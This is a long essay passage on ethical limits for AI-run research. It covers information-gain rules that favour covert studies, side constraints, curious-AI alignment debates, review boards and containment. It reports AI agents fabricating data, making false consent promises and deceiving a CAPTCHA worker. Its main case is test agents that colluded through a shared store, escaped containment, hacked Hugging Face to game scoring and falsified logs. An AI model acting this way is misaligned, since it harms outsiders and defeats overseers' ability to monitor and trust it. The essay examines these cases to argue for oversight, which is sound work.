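Whatever the observer tries to predict counts as interesting. If it tries to predict how people react to bad news, then frightening them in new ways could count as both novel and learnable. Hughes and colleagues don't treat novelty and learnability as a complete goal, because they also want open-ended AI to produce knowledge that people can understand and benefit from. But that requirement has to come from outside the definition. The definition also has no stopping point, because a system that meets it must always go on to produce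 something less predictable.

### Expected information gain

There is a standard rule for choosing the next experiment, which the British statistician Dennis Lindley set out in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). It says to pick the experiment with the highest expected information gain:

expected information gain = uncertainty before the data − expected uncertainty after the data

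Uncertainty is usually measured in bits. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Uncertainty is 1 bit for a question with two equally likely answers and zero for a question whose answer is certain. Nobody knows an experiment's result in advance, so the second term averages the uncertainty that would remain after each possible result, weighted by that result's probability.

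Suppose an AI system is testing whether a chatbot persuades more people when it makes up a personal story. At the start, yes and no are equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The system can choose between two designs. In the consented design, participants agree beforehand to talk to a chatbot that may mislead them. The warning puts some of them on guard, so the result is right only 89% of the time. In the covert design, the chatbot poses as a person on a public forum, and participants don't know there is a study. They behave naturally, and the result is right 98.7% of the time.

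After the consented study, the system would be 89% sure of one answer, which leaves

−(0.89 log₂ 0.89 + 0.11 log₂ 0.11) = 0.5 bits

The same calculation for the covert study leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty. The expected gain is therefore 0.5 bits for the consented design and 0.9 bits for the covert design, so the rule selects the covert one.

The formula contains only the possible answers, the possible results and their probabilities. The people on the forum affect the score only through the data they produce. If the chatbot humiliates some of them, the covert design still scores 0.9 bits unless the humiliation makes the result less reliable. Asking for their consent lowers a study's score because it changes how they behave.

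### A penalty or a side constraint

The obvious fix is to penalize the system for using a covert design. Suppose its developers subtract 10 points from the score of any covert study, and each bit of information is worth v points. The covert design then scores 0.9v − 10 and the consented design scores 0.5v, so the covert design still scores higher whenever a bit is worth more than 25 points.

A side constraint works differently. It removes every covert design from the list before the system scores anything.

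| Value of one bit | Covert design, after penalty | Consented design | Choice under the penalty | Choice under the constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | −1 | 5 | Consented | Consented |
| 20 | 8 | 10 | Consented | Consented |
| 30 | 17 | 15 | Covert | Consented |
| 1,000 | 890 | 500 | Covert | Consented |

Multiplying the penalty by ten only moves the switching point from 25 to 250. Any fixed penalty has a switching point, and the system reaches it on the questions that seem most important. Somebody also has to estimate the value of a bit, and a penalty would not stop anyone who overestimated that value as badly as the Tuskegee physicians did.

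The constraint reduces the information gained by 0.4 bits in this example, but the system may be able to recover them by repeating the consented study. If it ran the study four times with different participants, and each study's errors were independent of the others', together they would yield about 0.9 bits. The constraint would then add expense and time rather than reduce what the system learns. Repetition doesn't help if the studies' errors share a cause. For example, if knowing about the experiment always makes people resist the made-up story, that error will appear in every study.

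How well a consent constraint protects subjects also depends on how it defines consent. A system that may use only "consented" designs still scores higher if it finds the weakest form of consent that passes. Facebook's researchers, working without AI, used a weak form when they counted acceptance of the company's data policy as informed consent.

### Would a curious AI protect people?

Elon Musk has suggested that an AI system's curiosity could protect people. When he introduced his AI company, xAI, in July 2023, he said the safest approach was to build an AI that was as curious and truth-seeking as possible. He argued that such an AI would favour humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He preferred this to programming morality into AI, since somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

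If Musk is right, an AI that cares only about knowledge needs no separate rule against destroying its subjects. Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or it might study human happiness until it had learned enough and then turn to something else. He notes that scientists have sometimes built colonies of very contented rats and then gone back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown.

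Alexander also doubted that anyone could reliably build such an AI. Developers would reward it for actions that look curious, but several different goals produce the same actions during training. An AI that explored jungles and icy moons might be trying to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which is easiest if the solar system is empty. Or it might measure interest by complexity and find random noise more interesting than people. The novelty condition of Hughes and colleagues would exclude random noise, but not the control group. Alexander thought it safer to aim for AI that follows orders, because its owner could order it to be curious and later order it to stop.

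Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, make two similar objections in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. First, nobody knows how to make an AI want exactly what its developers intend. When xAI told its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Second, an AI that did care about truth above all else would be deadly, because keeping people happy and free is not an efficient way to produce truths.

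The Grok episode is good evidence that an instruction to seek truth can go badly wrong, though we can infer little from it about the goals of a far more capable system. The objection about efficiency is stronger because it still applies if the training works.

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligence probably wouldn't be curious in the way people are. Humans enjoy finding things out, but an AI could calculate how useful each piece of information would be for its other goals, and explore only for as long as that was useful. They imagine an AI that wants the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might use a whole galaxy to try different kinds for a million years, then make the best one for the rest of time. An AI like that would have reason to study people only until it had learned what it needed.

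#### What can be said for Musk

Musk gave a fuller defence in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said "these things are only probabilities" and that his approach was better than not trying. He also thought it foolish to assume people could stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are. If he is right about that, an AI that follows orders isn't a lasting alternative, and the AI's own values matter a great deal.

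His best argument is that an AI that wiped out humanity would lose all the information about how humanity might develop and gain very little, perhaps a tiny increase in the number of robots or solar cells. This makes sense on the information-gain view, because extinction can't be reversed and nobody could rerun human history to collect the data. An AI that was unsure what it might later want to know would have a reason to preserve humanity.

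He is also right that truthfulness matters in a machine that does science, as recent tests of AI research agents show. Alexander, one of his critics, agrees that it feels "creepy" to program the morality of one person or culture into AI.

In a 2026 podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Elon Musk why an AI would choose humans over other interesting things it could create. Musk answered that extra robots would all be identical. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, objects that an AI that wanted variety could make robots that differ from one another. Being more interesting than rocks isn't enough, because an AI that maximises interest would compare humanity with everything else it could make from the same resources.

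Musk argues that a curious AI would keep humanity alive because it would want to see how we develop. Even if this argument works, it supports only our survival. Curiosity about how syphilis develops led the Public Health Service to try to keep the men at Tuskegee from getting penicillin. People also behave more naturally when they don't know they are being studied, so an AI with no values besides curiosity would have some reason to keep us uninformed as well as alive.

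### An AI-designed study with 288 participants

AI systems have already run studies on people, on a much smaller scale. For *Closing the Empirical Loop*, Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2026) built a system of more than 50 AI agents and gave it three psychology projects. It has nine stages, including several that the AI Scientist doesn't need. It writes a study plan in advance, calculates how many participants it needs, and sets up recruitment on Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies.

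The system judged its research ideas on novelty, breakthrough potential and feasibility. Like expected information gain, the first two take no account of what happens to participants. Feasibility covers practical constraints, which could include what an ethics committee allows. The main protections came from people:

- An Australian human research ethics committee approved the work.
- The researchers chose the tasks, which tested memory for images, the ability to rotate shapes mentally, and the vividness of mental images. They supplied these ready-made, with participant information and consent included.
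- They checked the draft study and launched it by hand. Wehr and colleagues say that this step was not technically necessary, since the system could have published the study itself with a single command.
- Two experimenters monitored messages from participants throughout.
- The recruitment platforms kept participants' identities from the system.

The committee's approval worked as a side constraint in practice. The system could look for the best study that used approved tasks, but it couldn't go outside the approval to run a more interesting study. It also had software safeguards, such as limits on running time and checks on the code it installed, but these mainly protect computers.

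Of the 288 people recruited, 277 produced usable data. The first study found no correlation between memory precision and mental rotation. The second found that people with vivid imagery were no more influenced than other people by what they had just seen, and the third found that memory precision predicted almost nothing about spatial reasoning. Each study took the system about 17 hours and cost $114 on average, not counting about $4,500 in payments to participants.

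All three studies used the same data, which spared other people from taking part but weakened the third study. It had only about half of the 566 participants the system had calculated it needed, so its negative result is less convincing. Human experts praised the statistics and the coverage of earlier research, but they also found claims that the data didn't support and inconsistent participant numbers in one study. In another study, the plan set a threshold of 70% but the analysis used 65%. An ethics board relies on researchers to follow the plan it approved, so a discrepancy like this could matter much more in a drug trial.

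### The AI Village experiment

In a looser experiment in 2025, AI agents had to arrange the protections themselves. AI Village, a public project, gives several AI models their own computers with internet access and a shared group chat. The organisers asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects.

AI Village's *Research Robots* describes AI agents that decided to study how far people trust recommendations from AI. Their first plan called for 126 participants and 90 versions of the material, although they had no budget, and one agent invented laboratory rooms and time slots. The organisers stepped in because they worried that the agents would falsely promise people money, confidentiality and ethics approval.

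The agents then made an online survey. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, an AI-written summary that warns it may contain errors, says a human later had to object to another promise of confidentiality. Everything in AI Village is public, so the agents removed the promise and warned people that their answers would be public too.

Thirty-nine people took part. The survey asked for the last digit of their birth year, which the agents planned to use to assign each person to one of 18 conditions, but no agent set up the assignment. Without different conditions to compare, the answers couldn't show what affects people's trust in AI. The harm was a few wasted minutes per person, but by Freedman's standard even that is justified only if the study can teach something.

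GPT-5 also drafted its own survey, which made false claims about payment and ethics board review. It never shared the survey with the other agents or with any participants, so nobody was deceived. It probably included the claims because real consent forms usually mention payment and ethics review. But they would have misled a participant as much as if a person had lied to her. She would have believed that an ethics board was protecting her, and she couldn't have told from the form that this was false.

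### Newer systems

Both of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and AI research systems have become faster and more independent since then. Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) report in *SciIntegrity-Bench* that a system called FARS completed 100 papers in 228 hours in February 2026, without human intervention and for about $1,040 each. An ethics board can take months to approve a single study. If a system like FARS began to study people, a board could receive more protocols in a fortnight than it could properly read.

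An AI system can work quickly without having good judgement about research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors graded the work, and the study found that the agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. That was in July 2026, and the models have improved since. In human research, though, an agent that can run a study but can't make it worthwhile could still waste participants' time and expose them to risk.

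### Do AI research agents respect research ethics?

Recent tests mostly measure whether AI agents are honest about data. Yang and colleagues gave seven models 33 research tasks that nobody could complete honestly, such as analysing a file that contained no data. The right response was to say so and stop. Human judges found outright misconduct in 36 of the 231 runs (16%), and some kind of integrity problem in 34%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet committed misconduct in one of its 33 tasks, while Kimi 2.5 Pro did so in 12.

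When the data were missing, all seven models made some up, though they didn't always hide it. In Claude's one failure, the file had nine column headings and nothing under them. Claude reported 2,400 rows of sensor readings and wrote a maintenance schedule for four machines that did not appear in the file.

Yang and colleagues designed every task as a trap, so their results don't show that a third of ordinary AI research has such problems. When they removed the explicit pressure to finish the task from the instructions, hidden fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. The models still made up data just as often instead of stopping, but they were more open about it. In a study of people, an agent that behaved this way might invent participants if it couldn't recruit enough.

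Schmidt Sciences' *When Machines Learn to Imitate Science* reports that the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh and her colleagues also found open-source AI scientists inventing datasets. Some of these systems chose tests that made their work look better after seeing the results. The models that Yang and colleagues tested rarely made that kind of mistake, which suggests they had learned the familiar rules of data analysis better than they had learned when to give up.

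In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of behaviour with 82 tasks that a human research intern should find easy. The best agent succeeded at 68.3% of them. One group of tasks tests whether an agent will disagree with a person's instructions or abandon a hopeless line of research, and the best agents passed 76.9% of these. This matters for ethics too, because a research assistant sometimes has to refuse to carry out a study. But refusing a scientifically sound study because it would wrong its subjects is harder than disagreeing with a supervisor about a method.

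Wang and colleagues name research ethics as a weakness of current agents, but none of their four task categories is about protecting participants, and neither are any of the 11 kinds of misconduct in SciIntegrity-Bench. An agent could get a perfect score for honesty about data and still choose the covert persuasion study, run it carefully and report the result accurately. A more direct test would give an agent a choice between the covert and consented designs, then keep raising the stated value of the answer to see whether its choice changes.

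## Should AI-driven research have similar boundaries?

People have the same claims against an AI system that studies them as they would have against a human researcher. A woman who may get a placebo for three months needs to know that beforehand, whether a person or a program designed the trial. The Common Rule covers an AI-designed study whenever it would cover the same study designed by a person, and it leaves the same gaps for private companies.

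Ethics boards don't review AI-run research that has no human subjects, such as when a system writes code, runs it and measures the result. It is harder to say what should limit this kind of research. In July 2026, one such test led to a break-in at another company.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could attack computer systems, so it gave tens of thousands of AI agents exercises from a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to work alone in a sealed-off environment and passed if it used a particular software weakness to reach a hidden string of characters.

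*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the AI evaluation group METR produced with a researcher from Redwood Research, describes what happened instead. Some exercises were impossible by mistake, and agents given one began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave each other messages through a shared software store. Over five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their written reasoning shows that they joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

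The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but they assumed the scoring program would check the record of their work to see how they had got them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and informed law enforcement. OpenAI (2026) later said that its models had also used four accounts on four other services. According to a July report in Fortune (2026), another company, Modal Labs, reported access by OpenAI's agent.

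OpenAI was collecting data about its own models, so nobody at Hugging Face was legally a research subject, and an ethics board would have had no reason to review the test. Yet Hugging Face's staff had to work around the clock to contain an experiment nobody had told them about. Risk to outsiders is only occasionally an issue in research on people, as it was with the proposed Zika trial, but outsiders may be the main people who need protection in AI-run research.

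### Who should choose the questions?

In *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026) discuss nine ethical problems with AI systems that do research, and they put immoral research first. They worry that a system that picks its own questions could pursue discoveries that threaten health or the environment, such as a new biological weapon, or could waste money on questions of little use to anyone. They want people to vet both the questions and the results and, "with very few exceptions", to stay in control of where research goes. They also think people should decide whether to publish a dangerous finding.

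One reason to keep people in control of research is that a human investigator needs other people's help, and any of them may refuse or speak out. People don't reliably choose well, as the Tuskegee study shows, but that study ended after Peter Buxtun, a former employee of the Public Health Service, gave the story to a journalist. Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026) point out in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* that replacing people with AI agents leaves fewer people who could refuse or speak out. Hundreds of agents running on a few models are also likely to share blind spots.

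Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald also doubt that current AI can be highly original, because it finds its questions in gaps in the published literature. That doubt is much less convincing now that AI models have found previously unknown weaknesses in widely used cryptography. But a system that can make original discoveries can also make dangerous ones, so the case for human control still holds.

### Consent from outsiders

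When research will affect people outside the study, consent has to mean getting their permission. Computer security testers already get written permission from a company, listing what they may touch, before they attack its network. OpenAI never asked Hugging Face for permission because it didn't intend to test Hugging Face. In practice, researchers must therefore contain an experiment so that it doesn't reach people they haven't asked.

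Even a mild test of an AI model can involve an outsider. Hosseini, Murad and Resnik describe a test in which an OpenAI model needed to pass a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The model got a person to solve it by claiming to be visually impaired, which made that person an unwitting subject in an experiment on deception. A psychologist at most American universities would have needed an ethics board's approval to deceive someone in the same way.

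Individual consent can't work when a risk falls on everyone. If an AI system designs new viruses, nobody can ask all the people who might catch one, so a public body has to decide on their behalf.

AI may also make some covert studies unnecessary. Hosseini and colleagues describe a project that interviewed 1,052 people and built an AI simulation of each. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park and colleagues, 2024), the original paper, reports that the simulations predicted people's answers to a standard survey about 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Researchers could try a cruel or deceptive experiment on such simulations without hurting anyone, but the results would be guesses about real people, and would be least reliable for reactions the interviews didn't cover. The people interviewed should also have a say in what researchers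 ask their simulations, since an accurate simulation might reveal things they chose not to mention.

### Review before the experiment

Independent review is worth keeping because, as in medicine, researchers overrate their own studies. But a board can't review AI-run experiments one at a time. If a system proposes 400 experiments a day and a person needs 15 minutes to check each, the checking takes 100 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than twelve people.

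Software could do the first check and pass on only the suspicious cases. The AI system would run about 146,000 experiments a year. If one in 1,000 is dangerous and the software catches 90% of those, about 15 of the 146 dangerous experiments would still get through. A board should therefore approve a range of experiments in advance, including which tools, data and outside systems the AI may use, and the researchers should block its access to everything else. The Australian committee that approved an AI-designed psychology study did something close to this.

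*Risks of AI scientists* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that institutions use review boards trained in AI safety, and that those boards not rely on researchers' own disclosures. In principle, AI makes such independent review easier, because a computer can log every step an agent takes, while nobody has a full record of what a human researcher thought and did.

The logs from the Hugging Face incident were hard to use. METR had about 1,300 agent records, each extremely long, and had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, though it describes them as often unreliable. In about 7% of the records it evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the log. Reviewers therefore need records that the agents can't alter, and enough time to read them.

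METR's investigation was also less independent than an ethics board's review. Its team spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they could examine, excluded its own plans for fixing the problem, and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, and it says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. It also admits that it made some decisions about the text knowing that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. A reviewer that needs an invitation is vulnerable to this pressure. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

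OpenAI has moved some way toward advance review. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. This is much like asking a researcher for a protocol. OpenAI says it is still working toward a full safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind other safety-critical industries use.

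### Limits on risk

When reviewers weigh the risks of AI-run research, they have to include the risks to people who aren't subjects. They often can't estimate these risks, because nobody has seen the system do the task before.

Tang and colleagues think developers should therefore put safeguards before autonomy. They would have an AI scientist start with well-understood, low-risk tasks, and let it do more only as it meets safety targets. They would also limit its possible actions from the start. One system they cite could read files but not change them, so it could not delete anything even if it made a mistake in its reasoning.

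Drug developers similarly give a few volunteers a small dose before trying a larger one. But the body's response to a drug usually changes fairly gradually with the dose, while a new AI model may be able to do something its predecessor couldn't do at all. A good record with one model is weak evidence about the next, so the next one should probably start again with narrow permissions.

Reviewers also have to look at whole plans, because a check on each step would miss dangers that arise only when the steps are combined. Tang and colleagues warn that someone could ask an AI system for several ingredients that are harmless alone but dangerous together, and that an agent could do the same by accident.

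Their other proposals include certificates for developers and licences for users, similar to driving licences. Licensing would help with careless users, who are probably the larger group, but it would do little to stop someone who wants to make a weapon and can get a model without a licence.

### Stopping rules

A drug trial's stopping rule depends on its results. AI-run research also needs a stopping rule based on the system's conduct, because an agent can do something seriously wrong long before it has a result.

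Such a rule might have prevented the Hugging Face attack. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports similar behavior during training in May, about seven weeks earlier, when an OpenAI team saw an agent use a message board and access the internet. In a drug trial, researchers would have had to report a warning like that to the ethics board.

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions by the attackers over roughly a weekend, or about six a minute. At that rate, the attackers would have taken only three or four more actions in the 35 seconds after an order to halt.

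But someone has to notice the problem and give the order to stop. The agents began using their main message board on the evening of 8 July, and the attack started on 11 July, so OpenAI had more than two days to notice. By the time the two companies were in touch, Hugging Face had already begun to contain the attack. Detection was by far the slower part, so it matters that OpenAI's monitoring should now also stop a job automatically if a model reaches the internet.

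OpenAI has also stopped work for longer periods. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early signs that an upcoming model might reach the company's "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. These pauses delayed its work in a competitive industry, so they are reasonable evidence that it will sometimes stop. But the company itself decided when the danger had passed, whereas in a large drug trial independent experts would advise on that decision.

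Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. Many of the agents that started cheating at OpenAI were working on an impossible exercise, and in other tests AI models have invented data when they couldn't do a task honestly. Researchers could reward an agent for reporting that a task is impossible, and have a person check the report. Without that reward, the agent scores better by continuing to look for a way around the problem.

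### A person who answers for the research

Hosseini and colleagues warn that if an AI-run study goes wrong, there may be nobody fully responsible, because the AI isn't a moral agent and the people supervising it may lack the training to understand what it did. They suggest that research teams appoint an "AI guarantor", a named member who takes responsibility for the AI's work.

Resnik and his co-authors give the example of an AI system that calculates how much weight a roof can bear but fails to account for heavy snow. The roof collapses and kills 50 people. They think we could still hold people to account, including those who reviewed the work and the company that sold the system. Naming a guarantor beforehand would make it clear who had to check for snow.

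The guarantor risks becoming someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where an automated system fails and the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A guarantor who signs for hundreds of experiments a day would be in that position. The role makes sense only if she has time to check the work and the power to stop it. This would limit how much research one person could guarantee, which is a drawback but also a useful restraint.

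American rules already offer some basis for accountability. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, note that institutions can find a scientist guilty of research misconduct for acting recklessly, even if the misconduct was unintentional. They argue that using AI for research without reviewing its output is reckless, but admit that such a charge would be unprecedented and that scientists need guidance on where carelessness becomes recklessness. The federal definition of misconduct covers only fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, so it would apply to an agent's invented data but not to a break-in at another company.

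OpenAI didn't know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to an August report in Fortune (2026) on the company's post-mortem. If a human investigator said the same about her assistants, she would be explaining why she didn't stop them, but also admitting that she had supervised them poorly.

### Limits in the model and limits around it

Developers can train a model to refuse certain research, or an institution can prevent the model from doing it. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) is the best-known attempt at training such refusals. It mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but it sets firm rules for a few especially dangerous cases, such as helping someone make a weapon that could kill large numbers of people. These side constraints don't cover the ordinary wrongs of research, so if someone asked Claude to run a covert persuasion study on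 a public forum, it would have to rely on its broader training in ethics and Anthropic's other guidelines.

Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald doubt that such training is enough, because fixed rules can't anticipate every case and training data carry the moral biases of the people who chose them. A model may also fail to detect that a vaccine study could help someone design a virus that escapes the vaccine, and a very capable system might learn to get around its own limits. Bias is also a problem for ethics boards, whose members bring their own moral assumptions. The worry about new situations is more specific to AI, and there is evidence for it.

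In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training older models on cases much like a test improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over better. In December, Jack Lindsey wrote in the company's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a serious problem in research because the work is supposed to take the system into new situations.

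OpenAI's November safeguards rely more on the institution. A model has to pass one review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. During research, the main protection is containment. The company adds alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse for public release.

Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' tendency to refuse cyberattacks and switched off the filters it uses in its public products, to measure the most the models could do. The break-in therefore doesn't prove that trained limits don't work. It is better evidence about containment, which failed because the agents found a previously unknown flaw in the software store.

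Suppose a model's training fails to stop a harmful action one time in 100, and containment also fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both will fail together one time in 10,000. If a test removes the trained limits, only containment is left, and the failure rate rises to one in 100. Tests of dangerous abilities often have to remove those limits, so these tests need the strongest containment and the closest monitoring.

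Trained limits have an advantage in ordinary use because they apply wherever the model runs. OpenAI's reviewers can't see what a customer does in a private laboratory, but a model that refuses to design a pathogen will usually refuse there too. Trained limits work less well for models whose weights are public, since users can retrain them to remove the refusals.

### The case against new boundaries

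One objection is that existing rules already bind whoever deploys an AI system. Breaking into computers is illegal, whoever wrote the code. According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. On this view, no new committee is needed if courts make companies pay for the damage their agents do, because the companies will then have a reason to prevent it.

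Lawsuits work well for harm that someone can trace and pay for, and the break-in may turn out to be an example. They are less useful when the damage would exceed what any company could pay, as it would after a pandemic. Hosseini and colleagues also think existing frameworks are poorly suited to AI agents. Criminal law usually requires a person who intended or knowingly risked the harm, and there may not have been one in the break-in.

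The second objection is that people die when treatments are delayed. Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald acknowledge that limiting AI could mean giving up new medicines, and Tang and colleagues admit that more thorough safety checks make a system slower. If AI speeds up discovery, a month of review delays more discoveries than it used to. Suppose AI shortens the search for a treatment from ten years to five, and the treatment will save 10,000 lives a year. Finding it five years early would save 50,000 lives, and a six-month review would reduce that number by 5,000.

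Checking a program that screens molecules on a computer does not justify that delay, and hardly anyone is asking for such checks. Resnik and colleagues accept in their paper on authorship that molecular screening and carbon dating might one day run almost automatically. Delay is easier to justify for a system that can order DNA or reach the open internet, because a disaster there could kill more people than the delay would. So the amount of review should depend on what a system can affect, and most AI-run research could proceed with very little.

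Some researchers think the aim should be science without human scientists. In *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021), the biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed building AI systems that could make Nobel-quality discoveries with a high degree of autonomy by 2050. If such systems become better than people at judging experiments, human review of their scientific judgements may well only add delay and mistakes. But being better at science wouldn't entitle an AI system to decide what risks other people should bear, because Kitcher's point about value judgements applies to it too.

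A limit could also fail because companies and governments have strong reasons to ignore it. Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald raise this objection to their own proposal to keep AI systems from becoming fully autonomous. It is probably the most serious difficulty for a worldwide ban, but it matters less for rules about containment and incident reports, which are less burdensome and which a single country can enforce against companies that do business there.

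### The research exemption in European law

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of AI models before they go on the market, so its scope depends partly on what counts as research. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, because both had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers such testing.

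They have a reasonable case for the unreleased model that took part in the Hugging Face attack. The case is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model OpenAI named, if it was already on the European market. The Act also requires companies that sell the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development, so it is hard to read the Act as ignoring everything that happens in a laboratory. The exemption removes only the duties in the Act, so laws against computer intrusion still apply.

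A university group that trains a small model and never releases it shouldn't need a compliance department, so the exemption makes sense for research that stays in the laboratory. But at OpenAI, the work didn't stay there. Lawmakers could keep the exemption for contained research and withdraw it once a system reaches outsiders. For the most capable models, they could also require proof of containment beforehand, since withdrawing the exemption after a break-in would come too late to protect its victims.

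### What ethics boards ask about AI

Ethics boards mostly encounter AI as a tool in studies of people. Under SPIRIT-AI, a 2020 guideline for writing trial protocols, researchers testing an AI system that helps doctors should name the version of the system, explain how its output will affect decisions about patients, and plan how to find and analyse its errors. The version matters because an update during the trial can give later patients a different treatment from the one the board approved.

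When researchers use AI to analyse data, a board has reason to ask where the data will go. Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald warn that uploading records to an AI system may expose them to other users or hackers, and that a model can repeat parts of its training data. A participant can normally leave a study and sometimes have her records deleted, but it is very hard to remove what a model has already learned from them. The consent form should tell her that.

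These questions protect the people in the study. Long-range effects are outside an American board's remit, so it would have little to say about an AI system that designs toxins on a computer. Stanford University tried to fill this gap with a separate panel, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues describe in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). Researchers who wanted money from one of the university's AI funding programmes first had to explain how their work might harm society and what they would do about it. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, and its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, a lack of outside input in the research plan, misuse, and unrepresentative data.

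Of the researchers surveyed, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. That is encouraging for a process that held back their funding, though it doesn't show that the projects became safer. The panel had power over the researchers because their funding depended on its review. A company that pays for its own AI research has no such funder to satisfy, so a similar panel could make it wait only if the law required the panel's approval.
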